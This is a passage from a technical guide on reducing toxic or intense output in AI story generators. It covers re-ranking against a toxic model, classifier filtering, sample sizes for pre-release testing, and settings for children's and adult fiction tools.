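1. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts and collected about 130,000 of its continuations.
2. They trained a small GPT-2 on that text, which made it write much more toxic stories.
3. At each step of a new story, GPT-2 Large picked its k most likely tokens. The method then re-ranked them, favouring the ones that the toxic model found least likely.

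The table shows the averages before and after re-ranking, on the same toxicity and diversity scales as the earlier table of GPT-2 Large's results.

| Prompts and setting | Toxicity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Story prompts, k = 10 | 21.6 → 14.0 | 54.1 → 82.7 |
| Story prompts, k = 40 | 20.9 → 14.0 | 68.0 → 77.2 |
| Toxic prompts, k = 10 | 49.2 → 26.1 | 61.7 → 80.6 |
| Toxic prompts, k = 40 | 47.0 → 24.2 | 73.2 → 70.9 |

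Re-ranking increased generation time by about 40%, from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds per token. An older method that adjusts the model with a toxicity classifier took 0.330 seconds per token, reduced toxicity less and made the text very repetitive.

The gain in diversity may partly reflect odd word choices, which also raise the diversity score. GPT-2 Large supplied the k candidates, but its ranking of them had no effect on the final choice, so its tenth candidate could easily be picked over its first. The researchers ran no human evaluation because they didn't want to expose people to highly toxic text.

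Lower toxicity doesn't mean less violence. In one example, the prompt is "I want you to hit me." The detoxified continuation contains no swearing, but the speaker is still considering whether to hit the other person.

Another drawback was that mentions of minority groups fell by about half, from 0.030% to 0.014% of texts with story prompts and from 0.151% to 0.082% with toxic ones. If each figure comes from 5,000 texts, the first drop is from one or two texts to one or none, and the second is from about eight to four. These counts are too small to estimate the size of the effect, but the risk is plausible because toxicity classifiers often associate the names of minority groups with abuse.

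Some newer methods of steering away from a toxic model rule out implausible tokens first, which should help with the odd word choices.

#### Filtering finished stories

A simpler option is to generate a complete story, run a classifier on it, and generate another if the classifier flags it. This works with any model, including those without a temperature setting. It doesn't change the relative odds of the stories that pass, so a perfect filter would remove intense stories without reducing the variety of the rest. But users must wait for the whole story before they see any of it.

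Suppose 10% of stories are intense, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It will discard about 12% of all stories, and 1.1% of those that reach users will still be intense. If a user enters a premise so dark that 90% of the stories are intense, the application will need more than five attempts per accepted story on average, and almost half of the stories that pass will still be intense. For such premises, changing the prompt or declining the request is better than continuing to generate stories.

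The filter's mistakes can also reduce variety. If it wrongly flags 20% of harmless stories with dialogue in a particular dialect, but only 3% of other harmless stories, the dialect stories become about 18% rarer relative to the others. Users never see the missing stories, so they are unlikely to complain. Developers should include harmless stories with dialect, slang and minority characters in their tests, and check whether the filter flags them more often than other harmless stories.

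### Testing before release

The test should use the product exactly as users will get it, with the same model version, instructions, decoding settings, story length and filter. A test at a temperature of 0 is easier to repeat, but it is little help in predicting what a product will write at 1. The prompts should come from real users where possible and include both tame and dark premises.

A first round of testing can rule out settings that produce broken text. La Rosa counts how many outputs reach the length limit at each temperature, but somebody should also read a sample, because coherent outputs can reach the limit too. Among the cut-off Llama-3.1 outputs that La Rosa had a model check, all those generated at a temperature of 1.3 were degenerate, while all those generated at 0.7 were coherent but long.

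#### How many stories per prompt?

Testing one reply per prompt isn't enough when sampling is random. Larsen calculated how often a verdict based on fewer replies from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from five replies at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One reply per prompt | Three replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
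| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends generating one reply per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For tests that mix several temperatures, Larsen recommends ten replies per prompt, which matched the majority of all 20 replies 97.8% of the time.

These numbers are a minimum for testing story content, because Larsen studied refusals and a majority verdict can hide rare failures. If a prompt leads to a violent story one time in ten, the majority of its stories will almost always be harmless. The chance of seeing at least one violent story is 27% with three stories, 65% with ten and 95% with 29. Developers should record the share of intense stories for each prompt, not just the most common result.

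More stories per prompt are no substitute for more prompts, because stories from the same premise tend to be alike. If m is the number of stories per prompt and ρ is the correlation between stories from the same prompt, then N stories give about as much information about the overall rate as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten stories from each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 stories are worth only about 270. A good compromise is to use many prompts with three to five stories each, then generate 30 or more for the prompts that look risky.

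#### What to count and report

Developers should count violent, sexual and profane stories separately, both before and after filtering. Otherwise, a good filter can hide a setting that makes the model's stories much more violent. People should also check a sample of the classifier's labels at each setting.

A useful report gives the following details:

- the exact model version and reasoning effort
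- the software and its version
- the temperature, the truncation rule and the order in which the software applies them
- the instructions and the length limit
- the filter and its threshold
- the number of prompts and of stories per prompt

If a provider chooses the decoding settings, the report should say so and give the date of the test. The developer should repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

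### A children's story tool and an adult fiction tool

In a story tool for young children, one frightening story can matter more than many unnecessary rejections. Suppose 0.4% of its stories are upsetting, about the highest rate in the earlier study of children's reading stories. With the same filter, the tool would discard about eight harmless stories for every upsetting one it caught. These discards matter little because the tool can write replacements. About one in 2,400 of the stories delivered would still be upsetting, or roughly four a day for a service that delivers 10,000 daily.

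A developer needs a large test to show that upsetting stories are very rare. If none of n independent stories is upsetting, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer therefore needs about 3,000 stories without a failure, and more if many of them share a prompt.

A low temperature is a reasonable choice for this tool, but it won't make a dark premise safe. In the 2022 toxicity sweep, less diverse settings increased toxicity after toxic openings. Children will also type premises that adults wouldn't think of, such as a monster eating a younger brother. The tool could offer a fixed set of premises, or rewrite dark ones to be gentler before generating the story.

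An adult fiction tool also has to avoid blocking content its users want. A filter that catches 90% of violent stories would block most of a crime writer's work, and a different story without the murder wouldn't be an acceptable substitute. It makes more sense to let users set limits for each type of content, so that a thriller can include violence without explicit sex, and to flag only what the user has ruled out.

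Developers of a story-writing product need to test for both intense content that the user didn't ask for and dark scenes that the model tones down or refuses to write. A higher temperature might reduce one of these failures and increase the other. The people rating the stories should therefore see the premise and the user's limits, and judge whether each story fits them.
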